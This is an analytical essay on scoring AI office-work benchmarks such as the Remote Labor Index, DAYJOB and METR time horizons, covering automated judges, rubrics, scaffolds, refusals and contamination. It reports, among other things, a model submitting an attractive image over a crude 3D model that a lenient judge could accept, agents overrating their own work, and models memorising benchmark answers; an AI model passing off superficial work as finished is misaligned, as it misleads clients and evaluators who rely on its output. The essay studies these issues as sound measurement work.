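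Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. But graders agree almost automatically when almost every project fails. Two graders who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree 94% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence that graders agree on the rare successes, which determine the automation rate. The team's audit of every deliverable marked as a success is more reassuring. They expect agreement to fall as AI work improves and the decisions get harder.

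At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.2%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newer models also had better scaffolds, so improvements in the models may not explain the whole increase.

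Some early reports gave Fable 5 a slightly higher score. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, explained that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects, on which the model scored 16.1%. Even if it had failed all 22 remaining projects, it would have scored 14.6%, well ahead of Opus 4.8.

There seem to be no later results. The public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, still ranks Fable 5 first and lists no score for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or any Gemini 4 model. The 15.8% therefore probably understates what today's best models can do. Scale Labs acknowledges that manual grading is slow and expensive, which makes frequent testing difficult.

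### Why an automated judge accepted too much

The Center for AI Safety tried to solve this problem by using an AI agent as the judge. The agent opened both deliverables in real applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The team adjusted the judge's threshold on four older models until it accepted about as many of their projects as people had, 3.3% overall. The team then used the same judge on two newer models.

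The judge gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, while people gave it 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the judge's rate was 18.8% and people's was 8.33%. On 240 projects, that means the judge accepted about 43 from GPT-5.5, while people accepted 15, and about 45 from Opus 4.8, while people accepted 20.

One of the projects shows how a judge can go wrong. The client supplied an old floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a new plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was a crude, misshapen object without surface textures. To catch the fake, a grader has to open the 3D file and look at its geometry, and the Center for AI Safety points out that a judge that can't reliably operate the software won't do this. Good grading requires many of the same skills as the work itself,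 so the judge tends to have the same weaknesses as the worker.

The way the team set the threshold may also have contributed. Older models often failed in obvious ways, such as a missing file, that even a superficial inspection would catch. If newer models more often fail with work that looks finished, a threshold that suited the older models will be too lenient.

The judge still put the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. It overrated the two new models by similar amounts, 12 and 10 points, so they stayed in the same order. But the test covered only six models, and the two new ones were well ahead of the rest, which makes a high correlation easier to get. A developer could probably use a judge like this to check whether a new version has improved, but its scores are poor evidence that AI can do 18% of freelance projects.

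### Marking against a rubric

A rubric replaces one broad judgement with many small ones. Someone marking a financial memo, for instance, might check whether it gives the right size for an error in the accounts instead of deciding whether the whole memo is good. Small questions should leave less room for the marker's taste, and the answers show what the memo is missing.

When people grade work against a rubric, the weak point is often the rubric itself. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for the Remote Labor Index but abandoned them because work could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone. A rubric might require the right cut, a 3D model, and pictures in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring looked far better than earlier models' attempts, but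 the prongs holding the stone were crude. A jeweller would notice this immediately, but the model would lose no marks for it unless the rubric's writer had thought to mention prongs.

The other problem is the amount of labour that grading takes. DAYJOB, a test from the data company Surge AI, has rubrics with a median of 47.5 criteria for healthcare tasks and 57.5 for finance tasks. Its first leaderboard covered 30 model configurations, each with five attempts at 130 tasks, which required roughly 1.2 million verdicts. At one minute per verdict, one human marker would need about ten working years. Surge AI used an automated judge instead.

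*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes 50 healthcare and 80 finance tasks, which would take a professional an estimated average of 13.6 and 16.6 hours respectively. The requests are short, averaging 49 words in healthcare and 81 in finance, compared with 337 in GDPval's public tasks. The agent also gets a folder of files, about 20 on average in healthcare and 26 in finance. Some of the files are out of date or irrelevant, and the agent has to work out what the request leaves unsaid.

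In one task, a clinician asks the agent to review blood tests before sending home a patient with "textbook Bell's Palsy", a usually harmless facial weakness. But the chart mentions slurred speech and neck pain that began after moving furniture. These could be signs of a torn artery. The rubric requires the agent to challenge the diagnosis and recommend an urgent transfer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol considered a vascular cause, but decided not to question the clinician and found it reasonable to discharge the patient.

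The judge is an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. It opens the delivered files rather than relying on the tested model's description of them, recalculates figures where necessary, and gives a verdict with evidence for each criterion. Some criteria prohibit an action, such as recommending surgery that could make a patient's wound worse. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion.

Claude Opus 5.5 came first in September 2026, passing 24.7% of healthcare attempts and 23.9% of finance attempts. GPT-6 Astra was second, with 11.6% in healthcare and 21.5% in finance. The median configuration passed 0.6% in healthcare and 2.5% in finance.

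DAYJOB's judge may well be more reliable than the one for the Remote Labor Index, because it mostly checks facts and figures in documents and spreadsheets. But Finley and colleagues don't report how often it agrees with human experts. The judge also comes from the same company as the winning model, so favouritism is a reasonable concern given what OpenAI found about its own grader. Narrow factual criteria leave less room for this, but a sample of attempts marked by professionals would be much better evidence of the judge's reliability.

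Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) added 50 tax tasks in October with a more lenient standard, under which an attempt passes if it meets 95% of the criteria. Even so, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed only 10.8% of attempts, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 9.6% and Opus 5.5 with 9.2%. With five attempts per task, first and third place differ by four passes out of 250 attempts.

### Partial credit or a full pass?

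A full-pass rule makes small differences in reliability look large. Suppose a rubric has 50 criteria and a model meets each one 97% of the time, independently. The chance of meeting all 50 is 0.97^50, or about 22%. If the model meets each criterion 99% of the time, the chance is about 61%, nearly three times as high.

Criteria are not really independent, though. In one of DAYJOB's finance tasks, the agent has to decide whether a fund's reports are ready to send to the client. A price screen showed a share price in South African cents, but someone entered it as rand, which made a holding of about $260,000 look a hundred times larger. An agent that misses this error fails the criteria for finding it, calculating its size and holding back the reports until someone corrects it. Some tasks are also harder than others, so agents fail more criteria on them.

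The DAYJOB results show how strong this effect is. The table compares Opus 5.5's actual results with those we would expect if it met each criterion independently, assuming the same full-pass rates, 50 criteria in every healthcare rubric, and 58 in every finance rubric.

| Standard for passing | Healthcare, actual | Healthcare, if independent | Finance, actual | Finance, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
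| Every criterion | 24.7% | 24.7% | 23.9% | 23.9% |
| At most one miss | 37.8% | about 60% | 32.9% | about 59% |
| At least 90% of criteria | 62.4% | over 99% | 58.3% | over 99% |

About four in ten attempts by the best model missed more than a tenth of the criteria, so its low full-pass rate is not just a result of strict marking. If misses were independent, almost every failed attempt would have been a near miss.

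You can't work out a model's full-pass rate from its average score. A model that meets 97% of 50 criteria on average might miss one or two on every attempt and never get a full pass. Or it might meet all 50 on 94% of its attempts and only half of them on the rest.

Shepard and Salimans award no partial credit in AutomationBench because businesses don't want half-completed workflows. In the Meridian task, an agent could pass five of the six checks and still leave the support team unaware of a critical complaint from the customer. Partial credit can also reward doing nothing. The three checks for unwanted emails pass before the agent starts, so averaging the six checks would give an idle agent 50%. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which presents an open model for office work, removes the credit for such checks.

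An agent can also score highly despite making the most important mistake, because DAYJOB gives every criterion the same weight. Finley and colleagues point out that in the fund task, which has 20 criteria, an agent could find the $25.7 million overstatement, wrongly let the reports go out once someone had confirmed the currency, and still pass at a 95% threshold. In one of the tax tasks, a client asks whether to sell her flat in October 2026 or January 2027. Both dates qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but she would lose it if the sale slipped past August 2027. GPT-6 Astra did not mention the deadline in any of its five attempts, while Opus 5.5 mentioned it every time. If only one or two criteria cover the deadline, an answer that omits it might still pass at 95%.

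Full passes also have serious problems. They depend on how finely the writer divides up the work. With 100 independent criteria instead of 50, the model that meets each one 97% of the time would get a full pass about 5% of the time instead of 22%, although its work is no worse. Full passes also magnify the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of the criteria that a deliverable meets, and these mistakes are independent, a perfect deliverable with 50 criteria would pass only 61% of the time. Finley and colleagues don't report how often professionals would pass, so it's hard to know how far 24% is below a competent human's pass rate.

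Counting only full passes can also hide progress. *Occamy-1.0* reports partial credit as well as the full-pass rate on AutomationBench because the full-pass rate hides most of the changes between successive versions of the model during training. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* also reports both measures. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with full passes on 45.9% of 122 public tasks and an average score of 77.4%. Opus 5.5 has more full passes than GPT-6 Astra (43.4% against 42.6%) but a lower average score (71.6% against 73.1%), so their order depends on the measure.

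Artificial Analysis has tried a compromise on Zapier's private tasks. *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) divides nearly 12,000 checks into objectives, which the agent must achieve, and guardrails, which are satisfied at the start and must stay that way. The main score is the share of objectives completed without breaking any guardrails. According to Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, Gemini 4 Carbon completes 94% of objectives when guardrails are ignored and 77.8% when they count. Under Zapier's full-pass rule, the same model's best scores range from 46% in support to 68% in operations, except in human resources, where its best score is below 46%.

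All three figures can be useful to a buyer. If an agent will update customer records overnight with nobody watching, the full-pass rate matters most, because someone has to find and repair every partial failure. If an accountant will check a draft anyway, a model that meets 94% of the criteria could save a lot of time, as long as the missing 6% is easy to spot. For that use, it would make more sense to require a few critical criteria, such as the tax deadline, and give partial credit for the rest.

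## How is a model's result compared with a person's work?

A model's score is easier to interpret when we know how people do on the same tasks. A record of people's results, called a human baseline, can measure quality or time. In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, graders compare the model's deliverable with a professional's. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead records how long people need for each task and uses that time to measure the task's difficulty. It then calculates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

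### What goes into a human baseline

The comparison depends heavily on who the people are. METR recruited skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) accepts that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. If METR's recruits need four hours for a job and a top engineer needs two, a model that succeeds at such jobs half the time has a horizon of four hours when measured against the recruits and two hours when measured against the top engineer.

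Pay affects who takes part and how hard they try. Clients in the Remote Labor Index paid about $22 an hour on average, while a typical GDPval task is worth about $37 an hour at the occupation's median wage. The two groups of professionals come from different labour markets, so "as good as the professional" probably isn't the same standard in both. A freelancer paid a fixed price has a reason to stop as soon as the client will accept the work, while someone paid by the hour has less reason to hurry.

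People also work faster when they know the background. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and require no knowledge of a particular program's code. That is fair to the model, which also starts with no background. But a newcomer may need a day for a repair that the program's maintainer could make in an hour. If a company employs the maintainer, a horizon based on the newcomer's time makes the model look more useful than it is.

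When METR estimates how long a task takes people, it leaves out failed attempts, because people often failed for reasons that had nothing to do with the task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, if one engineer finishes in 3 hours, another in 12, and a third gives up after 20, the task counts as 6 hours long (the square root of 3 × 12). An ordinary average of the two successful times would be 7.5 hours. The third engineer's 20 hours don't affect the result, even though they suggest that the task is longer.

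Some tasks have no successful human attempts to average, so a researcher estimates the time, sometimes with an expert's help. Time Horizon 1.1, the set that METR used in early 2026, has 228 tasks, of which 66 are very short. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 96 longer tasks with times from human attempts, which leaves another 66 that depend on estimates. Most of the longest tasks have estimated times, so the human times are least reliable at the lengths where the best models are tested.

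Even the measured times are rough. In a March note on its statistical choices, METR (2026) calculated that 80% of times from single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's "true" length, and 80% of estimated times fall within a factor of four.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

The calculation has five steps:

1. People attempt each task under timed conditions, and METR averages the successful times.
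2. Each model attempts each task, usually eight times, and every attempt either passes or fails.
3. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve of success against the logarithm of human time.
4. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.
5. METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates to find how quickly they double.

The curve has this formula:

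chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β is the slope, or how quickly success falls each time the task doubles in length. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same kind of curve, but with a difficulty calculated from the models' scores instead of human time.

If a model has a horizon of 27 hours and an illustrative slope of 0.6, a task that takes a person about 3.4 hours is one eighth as long as its horizon. That is three halvings, so the exponent is −0.6 × 3 = −1.8, and the model's chance of success is about 86%. On a 54-hour task, its chance is about 35%.

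METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives 80% horizons, which come from the same curve. In this example, the chance of success is 80% when 0.6 × log₂(27 / t) equals the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. The 80% horizon is therefore about 5.4 hours, roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon.

Many tasks resemble one another, so METR groups them into families and divides each task's weight by the square root of the family's size. A family of 16 similar tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated ones.

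A horizon of 27 hours means that the work would take a person 27 hours. People often misread it as the time a model can work alone, but models usually finish the same work much faster.

At its 50% time horizon, a model can probably do some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, so running it again helps less than you might expect. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that models passed all their attempts at a task or failed them all in 83% of cases. If the attempts were independent, that would have happened in only about 60% of cases.

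### METR's update of November 2026

By early 2026 the best models were close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, as none of the tasks took a person more than 30 hours. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, but that figure depended heavily on a few tasks. Without the publicly available tasks, it fell to just over 7 hours.

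METR also recalculated Opus 4.6's results as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model had actually failed a few very easy tasks, and these failures made the fitted curve flatter, which raised its predicted success rate on long tasks. Without them, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% sooner. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. A model can therefore improve and still get a shorter 50% horizon, at least when there are too few long tasks to constrain the curve.

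METR responded by adding much longer and harder tasks. On these, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour for the best model of March 2025. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had given a long-run doubling time of seven months, or little more than threefold growth each year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

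The 27 hours apply to mostly software tasks with answers that a program can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the human times for the new, longer tasks are estimates, and models did worse on a separate group of tasks requiring judgement. Matt Putz of METR expects trends to remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to check.

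METR's software tasks have also been tidier than most real work. METR rates tasks on sixteen signs of "messiness", and its earlier set averaged 3.2 out of 16, with no task above 8. Models are almost certainly getting better at software work that can be checked, but I would not rely much on the difference between a horizon of 20 hours and one of 27.

### Two checks of METR's data

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 earlier tasks. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data. They found that the assumption roughly held except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely rose, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes was hardly more difficult for the models than one that takes 3 minutes.

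Equal jumps on METR's chart don't always represent equal progress. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The correction mostly changes the estimates for models from around the time of GPT-4, moving some of them outside METR's original 95% intervals. It barely changes the estimates for the strongest models in the data.

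The second check concerns the human times, which METR treats as exactly known even when they come from one attempt or a guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in these times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours would become 12 or 62.

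It makes sense that the trend is steadier than the horizons. If every human time were twice as long, every horizon would double too, but the time between doublings would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the errors changed with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler points out that this could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because the recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest. The public data can't rule this out.

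The longest tasks, however, may be shorter than estimated, because when measurements are noisy, the tasks that appear longest tend to be ones whose length was overestimated. METR's rough correction for this lowered the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

Neither check undermines the link in software between how long a task takes a person and how hard it is for a model. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks from the models' results and found that a straight-line fit against the logarithm of human time explained 81% of the variation in difficulty. That is a strong relationship for a single measure, but it was found on one kind of work.

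### Is longer work always harder?

The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects in the Remote Labor Index by how long they had taken the freelancers and found that models' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Models failed at some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game, but finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours. The Center therefore decided not to report time horizons for the index. The evidence is limited, since even Claude Fable 5 succeeded on only about 38 of the 240 projects, but it shows no sign that success falls steeply as projects get longer, which METR's method requires.

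*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) has much more data. The team, from the research group MIT FutureTech, took tasks from O*NET and used GPT-4 to select those where a language model might save at least 10% of the time. They wrote two concrete versions of each task and gave each version to five models from a pool of more than 40. People with experience of the job rated the answers from 1 to 9 and said how long the task would take. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits as at least "minimally sufficient".

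Across more than 3,000 tasks and 17,000 ratings, about 60% of the answers passed. The pass rate fell slowly as tasks got longer. Starting from that average, making a task ten times as long lowers the pass rate to about 52%. With the slope of 0.6 per doubling used in the example of METR's method, it would fall to 17%.

The table shows how this affects a time horizon, using an imaginary model with a horizon of 27 hours. One column uses the steep slope from the example, and the other uses the slope that Mertens and colleagues found.

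| Human time for the task | Success with the steep slope | Success with the flat slope |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 97% | 63% |
| 2.7 hours | 88% | 58% |
| 27 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 270 hours | 12% | 42% |

With the steep slope, the horizon separates work the model can usually do from work it usually can't. The flat slope makes that division much weaker and would put the 80% horizon at about three seconds.

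Doubling times become misleading for the same reason. Mertens and colleagues calculate a doubling time of 3.8 months, almost the same as METR's 3.6, even though the pass rate on tasks of a given length rose by only 8–11 percentage points a year. When the curve is flat, a small rise moves the point where it crosses 50% a long way. With the steep slope, a doubling time of 3.6 months would take a model from 50% to about 88% in a year on tasks of the same length.

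The true slope may be somewhat steeper than the reported one, because nobody timed the work and random errors in the raters' time estimates would flatten the curve. "Minimally sufficient" is also a low standard, although the curve was just as flat when only answers of average or superior quality counted. The newest models in the study date from 2025.

The slope also varied between types of job. In about a quarter of them, a tenfold increase in task length lowered success by 6 to 23 points, and in the others the researchers couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. In GDPval, however, success rates fell steadily with length, which is evidence that length matters in at least some office work.

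Longer tasks are probably harder for models partly because the steps depend on each other. If a program needs 10 steps in a row and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it succeeds about 60% of the time. With 100 steps, it almost never succeeds unless it can find and correct its mistakes. But a long assignment may consist of separate pieces, such as 50 product descriptions, where a mistake in one doesn't spoil the others. In a mixed set of tasks, differences between fields also matter. METR found horizons in mathematics similar to those in software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a computer screen, partly because the models interpreted images poorly.

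This is a problem for attempts to convert one kind of result into the other. *BRIDGE* uses the line fitted to METR's data to estimate how long people would need for tasks in other tests, including GDPval. The estimate could be far off for a nursing care plan or a sales presentation, because the tasks of that kind that are hardest for models may not be the ones that take people longest.

### Where time horizons are useful

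Time horizons work best for tracking AI progress on software tasks over several years. They put models that can barely complete a one-minute task on the same scale as models that complete multi-day projects, which no single percentage can do. METR considers the long-run trend more important than any one model's figure, and sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last.

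Extending the trend into the future is riskier. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable statistical models to the same results. The models match past results equally well but give very different forecasts. Nguyen and Fithian add that tasks longer than the current ones might be unusually easy or hard for their length, as those between 2 and 30 minutes were.

A task isn't necessarily safe to delegate just because it is shorter than a model's horizon. METR notes that some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. In the example with a horizon of 27 hours, the curve reaches 98% at about 18 minutes. Even that figure is doubtful, because a curve fitted to a few hundred tasks predicts rare failures poorly. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, almost none of them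 faulty. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work that can be automated, since a model that needs help half as often may need more complicated help each time.

Results from inside the AI companies support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons for real work at OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's data using the Epoch Capabilities Index. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a good reason not to read METR's hours as the length of assignment that staff can hand to a model, but it doesn't mean that the models are 33 times worse at real work, because an 80% horizon is very sensitive to the slope. In the 27-hour example, halving the slope to 0.3 cuts the 80% horizon from 5.4 hours to 1.1 without changing the 50% horizon.

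Outside software, it helps to plot success against human time before calculating a horizon. A horizon is a reasonable summary if success falls steeply as tasks get longer. If the curve is nearly flat, as on the Remote Labor Index, an architect or a video producer would learn more from the success rate for each type of project.

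## What can make a score too high or too low?

Leading models often score within a few points of each other, and the way a tester runs a test can easily change a score by more than that. A short time limit, awkward tools or a safety filter can make a score too low, while leaked answers, selective reporting and cheating can make it too high. Faulty tasks can raise or lower a score.

### Too little time and the wrong tools

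When the Remote Labor Index began in 2025, agents had one hour for each project, although the freelancers had needed 29 hours on average. Brand and Burnham add that the agents' computers lacked much of the relevant software. One scaffold ran on Linux, which doesn't support Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so agents had to use weaker substitutes. Another pushed agents towards particular image and video generators, and the videos made this way had the generators' weaknesses, such as garbled lettering.

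Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4%, even though the team had added software and extended the time limit before testing it. Poor conditions were therefore probably not the main reason for its low score.

By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety was giving agents much more help. They had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a powerful graphics processor when a project needed one. They ran in Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, the scaffolds that programmers use every day, with an added tool for operating a screen and mouse. Because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work, a second agent reviewed it as a demanding client would. It opened the files, compared them with the brief, and sent the work back until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, which costs more per unit of text.

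The best automation rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% over this period. Running one of the 2025 models under the new conditions would show roughly how much of the increase came from the better set-up.

The new conditions also affect what the result means for a buyer. The full $150 for a project is less than a quarter of the average freelancer's fee but three quarters of the median fee. Most people who give a model a job also don't pay a second agent to criticise the result. The 15.8% may be a fair estimate of what Fable 5 could do with good support, but too high as a forecast of what a small business would get from a single request.

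Extra tools don't always help. Mercor's scaffold for APEX-Agents offers 79, including one for editing a document's footer, and the model has to manage which ones it keeps available. Many only repackage common Python libraries that models can already use, so the model has to use unfamiliar commands for tasks it could do without them. Brand and Burnham suspect that a coding scaffold such as Claude Code would produce higher scores, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

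A time limit can make a model's score too low. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re tested OpenAI models on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. When they moved the models from Codex to another scaffold, Terminus 2, accuracy fell by up to 29.9 points. Raising the time limit for each task closed the gap, because the models could do the work in Terminus 2 but needed longer than in Codex.

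### How much does the scaffold matter?

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed comparison. Its 100 everyday tasks are based on patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. It tested 19 models in up to five scaffolds, at three effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it acts. Models attempted each task three times in each setup, for a total of 84,600 attempts. Most tasks come with a folder of messy files, typically almost 200, and only a full pass counts.

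Among the 18 models tested in all five scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst model in one scaffold was 47.9 points, compared with 8.3 points between the best and worst scaffold for one model. For someone choosing from all 18, the model therefore matters much more than the scaffold. But for the five highest-scoring models, the gaps were 7.9 points between models and 9.6 between scaffolds.

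The gap between those five models is small partly because Koc and colleagues picked them for their high scores. But many buyers are also choosing among strong models, because they have already ruled out the weaker ones. The table gives the five models' pass rates in the two scaffolds made by leading developers.

| Model | In Claude Code | In Codex | Average of five scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.4% | 64.7% | 62.5% |
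| Claude Fable 5.2 | 63.0% | 60.0% | 61.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2% | 63.6% | 61.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 56.6% | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.1% | 63.7% | 58.7% |

Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6 Astra by 7.6 points in Claude Code and loses to it by 4.7 in Codex. A tester who used only one of these scaffolds would be confident about which model is better, but the answer would depend on the scaffold. An advantage for models in their own developer's scaffold doesn't fully explain the differences, because GPT-6.2 Astra scores almost the same in both and Google's Gemini does much better in OpenAI's Codex. With only 100 tasks, differences of two or three points don't mean much.

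The lead author works for the foundation behind OpenClaw, one of the five scaffolds. OpenClaw came third on average, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

The effort setting can matter more than the scaffold. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 50.5% of attempts at its lowest setting, which put it fifth, and 66.4% at its highest, which put it first. Eighteen of the 19 models did better at their highest setting than at their lowest. The other, Gemini 4 Carbon, did 4.1 points worse. Running every model at the same named setting, such as "high", doesn't make the conditions equal, because each developer decides how much reasoning that name stands for.

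These tests have no single correct setup. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It recommends using one standard scaffold to compare models, and leading products such as Claude Code to find out how much a model can do. Testers who customise the scaffold for each model could end up tuning it to the test, even though customising might seem fairer.

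### Should a refusal count as a failure?

On GDPx, developers' safety filters sometimes block tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment. A blocked task gets no credit, even if the model could have done it. According to Kan and colleagues, this lowers the overall scores of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 and probably explains why Google's Gemini 4 Neon leads in biology.

The effect could be large. A model that can do 25% of the tasks in each of the eleven fields would score 18% if a filter blocked everything in three fields of average size. An equally able model without the filter would score 25% and look clearly better.

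Kan and colleagues also publish a second ranking without the three affected fields, and an OpenAI model leads that one too. But the second ranking also gives partial credit in law and finance, where the main one normally requires a full pass, so comparing the two doesn't show how much refusals matter. That would require removing the three fields and keeping the marking the same.

They consider either ranking defensible. A biologist who needs the work done is right to count a refusal as a failure, while someone who wants to know how intelligent the model is would find that unfair. Counting refusals as failures could be dangerous for a safety team, because a low biology score might show only that the filter works, and anyone who got past the filter would have the model's full ability.

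Another option is to leave out the affected tasks, as happened with Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam. This raises the score if those tasks were harder than the rest. Reporting separate figures for tasks completed, failed and refused would be more informative and would let readers decide how to combine them.

Even a test without the filters might understate what a model can do, because the model itself can refuse tasks. Kan and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra has weaker filters than GPT-6 Astra but refuses some of the tasks that the older model's filters blocked.

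### Answers the model has already seen

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from public software projects, which many AI developers use as training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a check for whether models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. GPT-5 questioned three models about each task for up to 15 turns, trying to draw out details of the solution. One judge model looked for details that the tested model could know only from training, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away.

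All three models had clearly seen some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced one programmer's fix exactly from a short extract of the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment in the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recalled details of a task's description and solution from its ID alone.

This proves that the models had seen some answers, but it doesn't show how much that helped them. The best evidence of an advantage is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that wasn't in the task description, and the model's reasoning mentioned the software version that had introduced that setting. An expert on that project might have known this too, but such knowledge wouldn't help with a company's private software, which is what most buyers have in mind. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to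 do the same.

An agent with web access may also find the answer during the test. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task with information the tester didn't intend it to have and that wouldn't be available in the real setting. The Remote Labor Index is somewhat exposed to this, because its projects were real jobs and some of the results are online. Its organisers block the pages they know about, but copies may exist elsewhere. Brand and Burnham expect the overall effect to be small, since most tasks are private and few depend on very specific information from the web.

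GDPval has a different problem with the web. More than half of its tasks require research, and some are going out of date. About 5% cover a period that was in the future when the expert wrote the task. One requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model tested today can read about what happened, but the professional had to forecast it. If hindsight raised the success rate on these tasks from 50% to 90%, the overall score would rise by two points. Other tasks get harder as web pages disappear. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham found dead links in two of the 220 public tasks, and they expect more.

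Keeping tasks private prevents a model from memorising the answers, but not from practising on very similar tasks. Parsewave, the company that helped build ShellBench, has used the same procedure to make training tasks for leading AI labs. A model that has practised on hundreds of Parsewave's tasks may know the usual traps, such as an old record that contradicts a current one. This doesn't mean that any lab trained on near-copies of ShellBench, and the people who wrote its tasks had a lot of freedom.

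Whether such practice makes a score misleading depends on what the model learns from it. A model that learns to check the dates of conflicting records will be more useful in a real office, but one that learns where a particular company tends to put traps in its tests will only do better on those tests. If a model's lead disappears on similar tests from other makers, it becomes more likely that the model learned where to expect the traps.

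Testers can also look for the effects of familiarity by using newer material. Epoch AI did this with Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that is almost ten years old, and its 2026 sequel. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games at the hardest setting of the original and 35% at the hardest setting of the sequel. The sequel is easier at that level, but the best human players' win rate rises only from about 85% to 95%, so there is little sign that Astra relied on having read about the older game. Makers of office-work tests could similarly commission a few new tasks each year and compare the results with those on the old ones.

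### Reporting the best of many attempts

A developer that tests many versions of a model in private and publishes only the best result gets a higher score partly through luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, before releasing its Llama 4 models.

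The same thing could happen with tests of real work. Suppose a developer runs 27 equally good versions of a model on a test with 206 tasks, the size of GDPx, and each score has a standard error of 2.7 points. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring version will score about two standard errors, or five points, above its true level. That is more than GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Fable 5.2 on GDPx. In practice the versions would tend to pass the same tasks, which would make the effect smaller. Keeping the tasks private doesn't help, because this can happen even if no version has seen the answers.

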